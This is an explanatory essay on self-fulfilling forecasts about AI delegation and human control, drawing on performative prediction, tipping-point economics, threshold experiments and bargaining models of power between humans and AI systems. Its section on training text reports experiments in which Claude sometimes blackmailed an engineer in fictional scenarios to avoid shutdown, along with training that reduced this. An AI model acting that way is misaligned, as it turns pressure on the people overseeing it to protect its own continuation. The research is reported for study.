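Machine-learning researchers call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model labels a loan applicant as risky. The bank then charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that predict which patients will soon return after discharge and then give those patients extra care, which keeps some of them from returning.

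Developers usually respond to such shifts by retraining the model on new data, but the new model shifts the data again. Perdomo and colleagues define a model as performatively stable if it has the lowest possible error on the data that result from using it. Retraining a stable model on those data produces the same model, so it is a fixed point of retraining.

They also found a condition under which retraining reaches such a point. It depends on how much the data can shift when the model changes (ε), how sharply the model's error curve bends around its lowest point (γ), and how strongly a change in the data changes the slope of that curve (β). If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

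For a single published probability and squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition requires the slope of R to stay between −1 and 1 everywhere. The first version of R above meets the condition, with a steepest slope of −0.5. The second version and the S-shaped version fail it, with steepest slopes of −1.5 and 1.2. Corrections still converge for the S-shaped version, but the starting forecast determines which value they reach.

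A stable forecast may not be the most accurate one. If people score forecasts in the S-shaped version by expected squared error, where lower is better, the stable forecasts 0.15 and 0.85 both score 0.125. The stable forecast 0.5 scores 0.25, the worst of any forecast. The best score is about 0.097, which a forecaster can get by publishing 0.03, which results in a risk of 0.10, or 0.97, which results in a risk of 0.90. Exaggeration improves the score because it makes the outcome more certain and so easier to predict. The score also gives a forecaster no reason to prefer a society where humans probably keep control to one where they probably lose it.

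Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that if predictions affect outcomes but not the information they are based on, a forecaster can always efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on average, even if outcomes jump in response to small changes in the forecast. Yet these predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the largest possible error.

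*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known. This result applies to models with many adjustable numbers. A stable forecast of a single probability is much easier to find. If R is continuous and the forecaster can work out R(P) for any P, halving the interval ten times locates a fixed point to within a thousandth. A forecast that covers the reactions of every major government and company would be closer to the hard case.

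Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by letting the forecaster switch at random between models. They show that many standard learning methods produce a stable mixture, meaning no single model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture produced. This works however people respond. In the treaty example, a forecaster could publish 0.50 60 percent of the time and 0.51 the rest. The actual risk would then average 0.5, close to the average forecast. But on each occasion it would be either 0.7 or 0.2, so the method is little help in forecasting a single event.

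Most of this theory also assumes that people's response to a model doesn't depend on what came before it, which Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* as a lack of memory. But shifts in power have lasting effects. If a forecast leads companies to dismiss the staff who could take over from AI systems, publishing a corrected forecast will not bring back their skills. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to responses that depend on past models, but a sequence of forecasts can be stable while humans steadily lose control.

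### Does talk of an AI race cause one?

Some critics of AI policy argue that talk of a race, between the United States and China or between companies, helps cause one. Richardson's equations can show when such talk would have this effect. In the earlier example, a nervous pair of countries raced if both started above 10 weapons and disarmed if both started below. Suppose commentators persuade each country that its rival has half a weapon more than it does. For the nervous pair, the tipping point drops from 10 to 7, so two countries with 9 weapons each will race instead of disarming. For the calm pair, the same exaggeration only raises the resting point from 10 to about 10.3.

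A critic of race talk therefore needs evidence that governments or companies react strongly to what they believe about their rivals. Showing that talk and spending rise together is not enough, because real competition would increase both. False alarms are more informative. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, which added to pressure for more American missiles. By late 1961, US intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles, but the United States kept building more of its own. Belief in the gap therefore cannot fully explain the American buildup.

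Race talk about AI could also discourage racing. A company might give up if it hears that its rival is too far ahead to catch, and governments that fear a race might start to negotiate. In the first case, the companies' development efforts are strategic substitutes, at least for companies that are far behind. The claim that race talk causes a race is more plausible for close rivals than as a general claim.

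### Training on text about AI

AI systems learn from text that includes predictions about AI systems. If a language model is trained on many accounts of AIs that deceive people or seek power, it might learn to behave that way when told to act as an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

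The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and a second on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two others got the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of artificial documents, which described AIs behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The researchers gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful for gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 were held out to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

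| Training text | Harmful choices, covered questions | Harmful choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good portrayals help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. Adding bad portrayals raised harmful choices by 6 points on the questions they covered and had no effect on the others. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so the improvement can't be attributed to the removal of negative portrayals alone.

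Tice and colleagues then trained all four models further to be safe and helpful assistants. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good portrayals chose harmful actions 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on added bad portrayals now did better than the ordinary one, which we would not expect if the portrayals were simply self-fulfilling. The researchers suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They could not afford to repeat the training runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

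The AI company Anthropic ran related experiments on larger models. In earlier tests with fictional dilemmas, its model Claude had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspected that safety training had covered too few such situations, and that Claude therefore relied on what it had learned from the internet about how AIs behave. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

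The researchers trained models on fictional stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller experiment, the improvement lasted through further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses.

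Kutasov and colleagues also trained the AI directly on dilemmas like those in the tests. Examples in which it simply refused to misbehave reduced the average rate of harmful behaviour from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which it also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well and led to better behaviour in a broader assessment. Explanations of why an action is right seem to matter too, so the improvement does not come only from reading that AIs behave well. The researchers are unsure what makes the stories effective.

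Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that internet text portraying AI as evil was the main source of the blackmail. The experiments with stories are indirect evidence for this, because good stories could reduce blackmail even if something else had caused it. There is some reason for doubt because bad portrayals had only a small effect in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, though their models were much weaker.

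A warning about AI can thus reach both policymakers and later AI models. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers. Such a warning may help prevent the danger if policymakers act on it, but may make the danger slightly more likely if later models learn from it. Unlike the depositors in Merton's bank, who can't control what other depositors hear, developers choose what their models learn from. They can filter out the warning or add better examples, and Tice and colleagues found that adding good portrayals only in the last 1 percent of initial training achieved most of the benefit.

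These results provide little evidence about who will hold power in the long run. The experiments measured how models behave in short, artificial scenarios. In the earlier copying model, the AI share grows because organisations profit from delegating, even if every AI system behaves well. Better behaviour could make organisations more willing to delegate, so a favourable forecast about how AIs behave might come true and also speed up the transfer of decisions to them.

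## Does a tipping point hold when people see it coming?

In the copying model, organisations respond only to today's payoffs, and 40 percent delegation to AI is a tipping point. An organisation that looks ahead might accept a loss today if it expects enough others to follow. The threshold could then move or stop mattering. Economists have worked out when this happens in models with many small actors, and laboratory experiments show how small groups behave when a threshold is close.

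### Krugman's two equations

Krugman (1989), in *History vs. Expectations*, asked what determines which end state an economy reaches when more than one is possible. Most economists who had considered the question thought history did, because the economy's starting position sets the direction in which it moves. Others thought expectations did, so that the economy would reach whichever end state everyone expected.

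Krugman noticed a problem with the first view. If people move only gradually toward the better option, moving must be costly. But anyone who pays to move will care about future returns as well as current ones, and future returns depend on what everyone else does. If moving cost nothing, the starting position wouldn't matter, because everyone could immediately move to wherever they expected the others to go.

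The workers in Krugman's model choose between a sector with a fixed wage and one where the wage rises with the number of people employed. The organisations in the copying model face a similar choice. With x again as the share that delegates and 0.4 as the break-even share, the equations are:

dx/dt = γq

dq/dt = rq − β(x − 0.4)

Here q is the value to one organisation of having already switched to delegation. Switching becomes more expensive when many organisations switch at once, perhaps because they compete for the same engineers. Organisations therefore switch until the price of switching equals q, and γ measures how fast they can do so. If q is negative, they switch back.

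The second equation treats q as an asset. An owner who discounts the future at rate r wants a return of rq. Part of that return is the current advantage of delegating, β(x − 0.4), where β measures how much each organisation's payoff depends on the others. The rest is the rise in q. So rq = β(x − 0.4) + dq/dt, which rearranges to the second equation.

To see where this leads, let y be the distance of x from 0.4. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

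d²y/dt² = r dy/dt − βγy

As with Richardson's equations, trying e^(λt) as a solution gives a quadratic, here λ² − rλ + βγ = 0, so

λ = (r ± √(r² − 4βγ))/2

If r² is greater than 4βγ, both roots are real and positive. Every path to x = 1 starts above 0.4 and every path to 0 starts below it, as in the myopic model. If r² is less than 4βγ, the roots are complex and the paths spiral outward around 0.4, so some paths to 1 start below 0.4 and some paths to 0 start above it. Krugman calls the range of starting points from which either end is possible the "overlap". The outcome depends on expectations inside the overlap and on history outside it.

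With the invented values β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, 4βγ is 0.004. There is an overlap at r = 0.05, where r² is 0.0025, but not at r = 0.10, where r² is 0.01. The overlap disappears when r reaches about 0.063. If time is measured in years, the two discount rates correspond to discount factors of about 0.95 and 0.90, so a fairly small difference in patience changes whether expectations can matter.

People who discount heavily care little what others will do later. If β is small, people have little reason to care what others do at any time. If γ is small, payoffs will stay near their present level for years whatever anyone expects, so people might as well respond to present payoffs. Krugman's model therefore suggests that expectations matter more for a technology that organisations can adopt quickly.

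### How wide is the overlap?

An overlap can exist and still be too narrow to matter. Calculating its width requires knowing q at the moment the last organisation switches. Krugman set q at that moment to the present value of the lasting difference in earnings. Kyoji Fukao and Roland Benabou corrected this in a comment, *History versus expectations* (1993). Oyama explains in *History versus Expectations in Economic Geography Reconsidered* (2006) that once everyone has settled in one place and movement has stopped, a single person can switch for free, so having already switched is worth nothing extra and q must be zero.

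With this correction, the overlap in the example has a width of e^(−πr/√(4βγ − r²)), as long as neither edge would pass 0 or 1.

| Discount rate r | Starting shares from which either end is possible |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | none |
| 0.05 | 39.0% to 40.7% |
| 0.02 | 19% to 54% |
| 0.01 | 4% to 64% |
| 0.005 | 0% to 71% |

At r = 0.05, expectations can decide the outcome only if the society starts within about one percentage point of the threshold. So even if a critic shows that r² is below 4βγ, and hence that a tipping point can fail, this may have little bearing on the society in question.

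In the last row of the table, expectations alone could move a society from no delegation to full delegation, but they could not move a society back to none once 75 percent of its organisations delegate. However patient people become, the upper edge never passes 80 percent. Oyama proves more generally that when people are patient enough or can move fast enough, there is usually exactly one end state that they can reach from anywhere and that expectations cannot undo once they are close to it.

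The sum of the payoff advantage over every share from 0 to 1 determines this end state. Here the break-even share is 0.4, so the sum is proportional to 0.5 − 0.4, which is positive, and the favoured end is full delegation. If the break-even share were 0.6, the favoured end would be no delegation. Both ends would resist a change of expectations only if the break-even share were exactly 0.5, and Oyama treats such symmetry as a special case with little bearing on others.

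Foresight in this model therefore helps whichever side the payoffs favour overall, which need not be the status quo or the human side. Each organisation looks ahead only on its own behalf and ignores how its choice affects the others' payoffs. Krugman points out that a planner who counted these effects would move people differently.

Inside the overlap, the model allows some odd forecasts, though Krugman finds most of them "fairly silly". He describes a case where nobody moves for a long time, even though one option pays better now, because everyone expects the others to start moving the opposite way at some random future date. When that date comes, they all start. An observer would see no movement, then a sudden shift, with no change in payoffs to explain it.

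### Why far-sighted people may still wait

In Krugman's model, each new arrival raises everyone's payoff immediately. Adserà and Ray (1998), in *History and Coordination Failure*, assume instead that the benefits arrive after a delay, however short. They prove that, unless moving becomes more expensive as more people move, initial conditions then determine the outcome at any positive discount rate. People either stay where they are or move to the option that was better at the start.

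An invented example illustrates the reasoning. Delegating currently loses an organisation €1,000 a month, but it will become profitable in a year if enough others delegate now. Switching costs the same whenever it happens. Any organisation that believes this forecast can save €12,000 by waiting a year, and one organisation's waiting doesn't change the others' payoffs. So they all wait, the benefits never appear, and the forecast is wrong. More patience doesn't help, because patient organisations also do better by waiting.

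Moving early makes sense only if moving later would be harder or more expensive. Adserà and Ray mention the settlers of the American West, for whom arriving first was probably much harder than coming later by train. In fast-growing cities, by contrast, latecomers may well pay more to settle. Adserà and Ray suggest that a government could encourage people to move by subsidising the first to do so, for example with tax holidays, so that moving later becomes more expensive.

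Whether a forecast of a tipping point fulfils itself may depend on whether organisations are moving towards AI or away from it. If AI services get cheaper and easier to install as more organisations use them, each organisation has a reason to let others go first, so a forecast of full delegation would not fulfil itself. Organisations that want to return decisions to people might instead have a reason to move early. If the supply of experienced staff is limited, those who rehire early will get them cheaply and latecomers won't, so expecting a general return to human decision-making could help bring it about. But if early rehiring led to new training programmes, organisations would again have a reason to wait.

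*Friction and the Multiplicity of Equilibria* (Karp and Paul, 2005) combines a delay with Krugman's assumption that moving costs more when many people move at once. Some overlap can survive the delay, but it shrinks as moving gets easier, the reverse of what happens without the delay. In a simplified version of Krugman's model without discounting, the overlap appears when the paper's speed parameter γ reaches 1 and covers every starting point once γ reaches 2. When payoffs respond one period late, the overlap covers a share of 1/(γ + 1) of the starting points, which is a third at γ = 2 and a tenth at γ = 9. People who can move cheaply go where the payoff will be better next period, because they know they can move again later.

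Even a delay that is short compared with the time people take to move can have this effect. Karp and Paul warn that a modeller who leaves out the delay because it seems negligible may get the role of expectations exactly wrong. So although fast adoption of AI made expectations more important in Krugman's model, it could make them less important if the benefits depend on accumulated experience.

### Random shocks can leave one path

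In the models so far, payoffs follow a fixed rule. *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (Frankel and Pauzner, 2000) lets them drift at random. Workers in its model choose between manufacturing and cottage production, but can switch only at random times. If payoffs don't drift, either sector can come to dominate from a range of starting points, depending on what people expect, but even very small random changes in payoffs leave only one equilibrium.

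Frankel and Pauzner explain this with the price of oil. Suppose manufacturing uses so much energy that everyone would leave it if oil reached $1,000 a barrel, whatever the others did. At $999, a worker knows that the price may well pass $1,000 before the next chance to switch, and that others will then leave, so the worker already chooses cottage production. The same then holds at $998, because others will leave if the price rises to $999, and so on down. A similar argument starts from a very low price, where manufacturing is better whatever the others do, and works upward. Frankel and Pauzner prove that the two arguments meet, so a rational worker has only one choice for every combination of oil price and sector size.

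The tipping point usually survives, but in a different place. Let ρ be the rate at which organisations discount the future divided by the rate at which they get chances to switch. If one applies Frankel and Pauzner's formula for very small shocks to an advantage of x − 0.4, the tipping point is at

0.4 − 0.2/ρ

With a discount rate of 5 percent a year, ρ is 2 and the tipping point is at 0.3 if organisations can reconsider delegation once in 40 years on average. If they can reconsider once in 20 years, the tipping point is at 0.2. If they can reconsider every 10 years or more often, the tipping point disappears, and the society moves to full delegation from any starting point. If the break-even share were 0.6 and organisations could reconsider every 10 years, the society would move to no delegation, also from any starting point.

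A government that wants to change this outcome has to change the payoffs, because announcements that only change what people expect of each other have no effect. The effects of a change in payoffs are also easier to predict, since they don't depend on which of several forecasts people believe.

The result needs three assumptions about the shocks:

- They can in principle become large enough to make either choice better whatever others do.
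- They persist, so that today's conditions say something about tomorrow's.
- They come often, so that conditions will have changed before a person's next chance to switch.

The first is the hardest to judge for AI. It requires that under some conceivable conditions organisations would stop delegating even if all their competitors continued, and that under others they would delegate even if nobody else did. A wave of disastrous failures might make them stop, and a very large cost advantage might make them delegate. Frankel and Pauzner also concede that their actors have to make complicated calculations, trust others to make them too, and agree on fine details of how the shocks behave. They leave open whether shocks would have the same effect under Krugman's assumption that people can switch at any time by paying a cost.

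A real society may also have no tipping point for foresight to remove. Karp and Paul cite Donald Davis and David Weinstein, who found that Japanese data were consistent with increasing returns but not with several stable resting points.

### Groups that know where the threshold is

In these models, no single person can affect the result. Laboratory experiments usually use groups of six to ten, where one player's choice can decide whether the group crosses a threshold. Many of these experiments concern climate change, and everyone loses if the group fails to raise enough money to prevent a disaster.

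Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2008. Six players received €40 each and decided in each of ten rounds whether to put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, they kept what they had left. Otherwise, each faced a risk of losing all of it. The researchers set this risk at 90, 50 or 10 percent and ran ten groups at each level.

A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 at the 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. So paying was clearly worthwhile for the group only at the highest risk. Five of the ten groups reached the target at 90 percent, compared with one at 50 percent and none at 10 percent.

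The five groups that failed at the highest risk knew the target, the deadline and the odds. Even with that knowledge, a player who expects the others to pay nothing should also pay nothing, because one player's €40 can't reach the €120 target. Knowing the threshold gave these groups a good outcome to aim for, but each player still had to trust the others to contribute.

Early behaviour can also be hard to change. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which software made three players pay the maximum and three pay nothing for the first three of ten rounds. When the players took over, those who had paid nothing, and so were richer, continued to pay much less, although everyone knew the threshold. Groups whose players could announce how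 much they intended to give were much more likely to avoid disaster. The richer players could signal that they would make up the difference, and the poorer ones were willing to trust them.

In a 2021 study of social norms by James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler, participants' preferences gradually shifted toward a new option, but anyone who departed from what the others were doing was penalized. A simple threshold model correctly predicted in 96 percent of cases whether a group would give up its old norm. Many groups kept a norm that had become harmful to them, even when they set the penalty themselves. Most groups abandoned it when the researchers helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits of change. The participants were free to plan ahead, so the model's accuracy is a reason not to assume that intelligent people will use foresight to overcome a tipping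 point without help.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

In 2014, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how precisely a group needs to know the threshold. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, each of ten players could buy up to ten "weak" chips at €0.10 and up to ten "strong" chips at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Players first exchanged proposals and non-binding pledges, then bought their chips in a single round.

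When players knew that their group needed 150 chips, 80 percent of groups avoided the loss. In four other versions, they knew only the range from which the computer would draw the number.

| Possible thresholds | Groups that avoided the loss | Value to the buyer of one more strong chip |
|---|---|---|
| 145 to 155 | 40% | €1.55 |
| 140 to 160 | 0% | €0.80 |
| 135 to 165 | 0% | €0.55 |
| 100 to 200 | 0% | €0.20 |

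The last column explains much of this result. When the range is 100 chips wide, one more chip within it lowers the risk of losing €15 by about 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Adding the €0.05 that every chip pays brings its value to €0.20, far below its price of €1. When the range is 10 chips wide, the same chip lowers the risk by about 10 percentage points and is worth €1.55, so a selfish player should buy it, provided the others bring the total into the range. Within the range, a chip is worth more than its price when the width is below about 16 chips, and groups began to succeed between widths of 20 and 10.

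A strong chip was always worth buying for the group as a whole. Even at the widest range, it was worth €2 to the ten players together. But each player paid the full price of a chip and received only a tenth of its benefit, so players who understood the game perfectly could still fail. In an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, uncertainty about the size of the loss had no such effect.

According to Hurlstone and colleagues, groups that know a threshold exists but not where it is cooperate more than groups that face none, although usually not enough to avoid crossing it. When players know where the threshold is, their proposals, pledges and contributions match closely, but when they are uncertain, they pledge less than they propose and contribute less than they pledge.

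Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning halfway through could help a group that began unsure of the threshold to reach it. They recruited 240 people in Australia for a version of Milinski's game with six players, ten rounds, $40 each and a 90 percent loss for missing the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. In round 6, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

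The wider range did not improve cooperation. Groups given the narrower range cooperated more and fewer of them suffered the loss, but the improvement was not statistically reliable. Even with the narrower range, selfish players would have had difficulty reaching the threshold. If all six contribute equally and their contributions are treated as a single decision, the group has no reason to contribute much more than $124, which leaves about a 32 percent chance of missing the threshold. With the wider range, the group would stop near $100 and have about a 77 percent chance of missing it.

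Most warnings about AI and human control are much less precise than these. A forecast that humans will lose their influence between 30 and 80 percent delegation might persuade governments to do more, but it gives each of them little reason to believe that its own effort will make the difference. The experiments suggest that narrowing the range would help more than describing the danger more vividly.

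### AI agents as players

Researchers have begun running the same games with language models as players. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) includes a version in which everyone receives a benefit if at least a certain number of agents cooperate in a round. The group earns most when exactly that number cooperate, since any further cooperators give up their own payoff without increasing the benefit. If 150 of 300 agents are enough, for example, an agent can't work out from the threshold alone whether to be one of the 150.

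AI agents may not use foresight better than people, even though they can calculate the equilibria of such games quickly. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which puts language models into a collective-risk game, reviews earlier research showing that models can hold a correct belief or plan and then act against it. That research also found that the outcomes of standard games depend on which model plays, in which language and with what assigned personality. An AI system that forecasts a tipping point correctly may therefore still behave like a myopic actor. In human groups, however, people who delegated their decisions in the collective-risk game to artificial agents succeeded more often. This may be because programming an agent in advance commits its owner to a plan, or because people choose more carefully when they have to specify every move beforehand.

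### From the laboratory to contests over power

All players in these games lose if the group fails, but in a contest over power, some actors may want to cross the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that cooperation collapses when the range of possible thresholds widens from 10 chips to 20, which would give such an actor a reason to keep the threshold's location vague, for example by disputing measurements or withholding data. No player in the laboratory could do this, because the experimenter announced the range and everyone had good reason to believe it.

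The experimenter also fixed the threshold in advance. In politics, some thresholds arise from bargaining, and the parties can move them. Players in the laboratory couldn't attack each other, form a bloc or change the rules. The closest real case is probably a group of governments that all want humans to stay in control but would each prefer the others to accept the losses from slowing delegation.

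Even for these governments, the failure rates don't carry over directly, because the amounts at stake are so different. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, the loss was 15 times the price of a strong chip. If it had been 1,000 times the price, one more chip would have been worth about €10 to its buyer even with the widest range, far more than the €1 saved by not buying it. A government that regards losing control as an immense loss might therefore act alone under great uncertainty. But the extra chip is worth this much only if the others have already bought about 100. A player who expects them to buy none should buy no strong chips, however large the loss.

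## What happens when the two sides can bargain over power?

If humans and AI systems can both see that society is drifting toward AI control, and a fight would harm them both, they have a reason to agree on a division of power and keep to it. Such a deal is difficult because power helps its holder get more power. If a government hands AI systems control of the electricity grid, the government will be in a weaker position when the AI systems make their next demand.

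In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, a conference paper about states and territory, Fearon (1996) modeled two sides with complete foresight that repeatedly divide a resource. In the basic model they never fight, but one side may still lose everything through a long series of small concessions.

### The game

The resource has size 1. In each period one side, the proposer, announces a new division that gives it a share x. The other side, the responder, can accept the remaining 1 − x or fight. If it accepts, both sides receive their shares for that period and then bargain again. A fight ends the bargaining for good. The winner keeps the whole resource forever and the loser gets nothing. Fighting also harms both sides, and c is the size of the harm to the responder.

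The proposer's chance of winning, p(x), depends on the share it held in the previous period. A new gain therefore helps the proposer only in fights from the next period on, not in a fight over the gain itself. Both sides know the odds, the costs and the discount factor δ.

The examples below use invented numbers. The whole resource yields 1 per period, each side loses 0.5 by fighting whether or not it wins, and δ is 0.9. Holding the whole resource forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. With even odds, a fight is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 to each side.

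### Why nobody fights and the demands continue

The proposer will take as much as it can without provoking a fight. Suppose it held x in the last period and now demands y. If the responder fights, it gets

(1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c

If it accepts, it gets 1 − y now. In the next period the proposer will again push it to the point where it is just willing not to fight, so the future is worth exactly what a fight would be worth then. Accepting therefore gives

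(1 − y) + δ[(1 − p(y))/(1 − δ) − c]

The highest demand the responder will accept makes these two amounts equal. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

(1 − δ)y + δp(y) = p(x) + c(1 − δ)²

If p is continuous, a slightly smaller demand makes accepting slightly better, without jumps. The proposer can therefore always find a demand that the responder will just accept, although it may have to give some ground back. (A responder that is weak enough will give up everything at once.)

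The proposer also prefers such a demand to a fight. Suppose the two sides start with equal shares, and each side's odds of winning a fight equal its share. The responder gets 4.5 whether it fights now or accepts every future demand. Peace preserves the full 10, so the proposer gets 5.5 from peace and only 4.5 from fighting. Peace avoids the combined loss of 1 from fighting, and the proposer gets all of that gain.

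The responder can see the whole series of demands coming, but it can't stop them by threatening to fight over the first one, because the threat isn't credible. Accepting delays the fight by a period, which reduces the present value of the responder's 0.5 loss from fighting by 0.05. Giving up a slice of size s lowers its share now and its odds of winning from the next period on, for a total loss of 10s. It will therefore accept any slice up to 0.005, and it faces the same calculation in the next period.

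### Three ways of turning resources into strength

If the odds equal the shares, so that p(x) = x, the rule becomes

y = x + c(1 − δ)²

Each slice is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, and a responder that starts with half the resource loses it all in about 100 periods. With a discount factor of 0.95, each slice is 0.00125 and the loss takes about 400 periods. A myopic responder, with a discount factor of 0, would give up its half in one period.

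Patience slows the slide a great deal but doesn't stop it. It slows it less if a fight does permanent damage. If the loss is 0.05 in every later period instead of 0.5 once, a discount factor of 0.9 still gives slices of 0.005, but a factor of 0.95 gives slices of 0.0025, and the responder lasts about 200 periods.

Converting resources into strength faster has surprisingly little effect in this case. If a period were half a year instead of a year, and yearly discounting and the losses from a fight stayed the same, the slices would come twice as often but be about half as large.

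Fearon compares this with bargaining over something that has no effect on strength. In that case, the proposer would demand 0.05 at once and never get any more. When the resource does affect strength, the responder takes ten periods to give up the same 0.05, because it understands what it will later lose by making each concession. The proposer continues to make demands after that.

The outcome changes if the odds respond more or less sharply to shares. A simple formula for this is

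p(x) = 0.5 + b(x − 0.5)

with the result kept between 0 and 1. When the slope b is below 1, small changes in resources shift the odds only a little, which is called defense dominance. At b = 0.5, for example, a side with 10 percent of the resource still wins 30 percent of the time. When b is above 1, small changes shift the odds a lot, which is offense dominance. At b = 1.5, a side with 40 percent of the resource wins 35 percent of the time, and a side with 10 percent never wins.

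A division can last if the responder is just willing to live with it forever. Its share must then equal its chance of winning minus the cost of a fight spread over all future periods, which is c(1 − δ) = 0.05. Solving for the proposer's share gives

x* = 0.5 + c(1 − δ)/(1 − b)

Under defense dominance with b = 0.5, this division gives the proposer 0.6 of the resource and the responder 0.4, with the responder having a 45 percent chance of winning a fight. The distance from 0.6 shrinks by one eleventh in each period, so the division converges to 0.6 whenever both sides start with something. Even a proposer that starts with 0.9 gives up some of its share, because a responder with a tenth of the resource and a 30 percent chance of winning would rather fight than accept that division forever. If fighting costs more, a responder that starts with almost nothing may still lose what it has.

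Under offense dominance with b = 1.5, x* is 0.4, but now the distance from it grows by 1/29 per period, so 0.4 is a tipping point. A proposer that starts with 0.45 gets everything in a little over 60 periods. One that starts with 0.35 has to make concessions until it has only 0.05 left, after 47 periods. It keeps that 0.05 because the responder would lose as much by crushing it as the 0.05 is worth.

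| Proposer's starting share | After 20 periods, odds equal shares | After 20 periods, defense dominance | After 20 periods, offense dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

When the two sides start with equal power, the three cases look almost the same for the first 20 periods. By period 50, the proposer has 0.75 of the power in the first case, 0.60 in the second and all of it in the third. An observer who saw only the slow early shift in power would therefore learn little about where it would end.

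### Strategic actors can still produce a tipping point

The sides in this model look ahead without limit, but the share still follows a fixed rule from one period to the next, with an attractor in one case and a tipping point in another. The copying model of AI delegation, whose actors don't look ahead at all, also had a tipping point, at 0.4. The fact that real governments and AI systems would plan ahead is therefore not enough to refute a model with a threshold.

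The two models differ in what could move the threshold. In the copying model, the threshold was the share at which delegating became advantageous. In the bargaining model, it depends on the responder's patience and cost of fighting. Doubling this cost to 1 favours the proposer, moving the stable division under defense dominance from 0.6 to 0.7 and the tipping point under offense dominance from 0.4 to 0.3.

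The two sides may also differ in how well they use their resources. If the proposer wins 60 percent of fights when resources are equal, the stable division is 0.8 and the tipping point is 0.2. So defense dominance can preserve a mixed state, but the weaker side's share may be small.

Fearon assumes that a side with no resources can take no further part in the game, which makes total loss an absorbing state. Bargaining explains how a side could reach that state peacefully, but it doesn't explain why the side could never recover.

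The results also depend on who makes the demands. When each side's odds of winning a fight equal its share of power, neither side ever prefers fighting to keeping the present division, so the slide would go the other way if the responder made the demands. If both sides had to agree to any change, Fearon expects the division would stay the same.

Fearon proves that the bargaining procedure matters less when offense or defense dominance is stronger. The proof covers any procedure that gives both sides the option to fight in each period, as long as the path is peaceful and never reverses direction. In the defense-dominant example, every such procedure leads to a division between 0.4 and 0.6. In the offense-dominant example, a proposer whose share starts above 0.6 ends up with nearly everything, and one whose share starts below 0.4 ends up with nearly nothing. The procedure can decide who wins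 only when the proposer starts between those values.

### When small concessions stop keeping the peace

Equal patience is probably the least important of the model's assumptions. When each side's odds of winning equal its share of the resource, only the responder's discount factor affects the size of the slices. If elections made governments discount the next period at 0.8, they would give up 0.02 of the resource each period and lose half of it in 25 periods, however patient the other side was.

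Complete information matters much more, because the proposer has to know exactly how much the responder will accept. Suppose each side's odds of winning equal its share of power and the two sides start with equal shares, but the proposer doesn't know whether the responder's cost of fighting is 0.5 or 0.1. Slices of 0.001 are safe in both cases and give the proposer 5.1 in total. Slices of 0.005 give it 5.5 if the cost is 0.5, but they cause a fight if the cost is 0.1, which leaves the proposer with 4.5. If it has to choose between these two sizes, the proposer will risk the larger one when it thinks the chance of the lower cost is below 40 percent.

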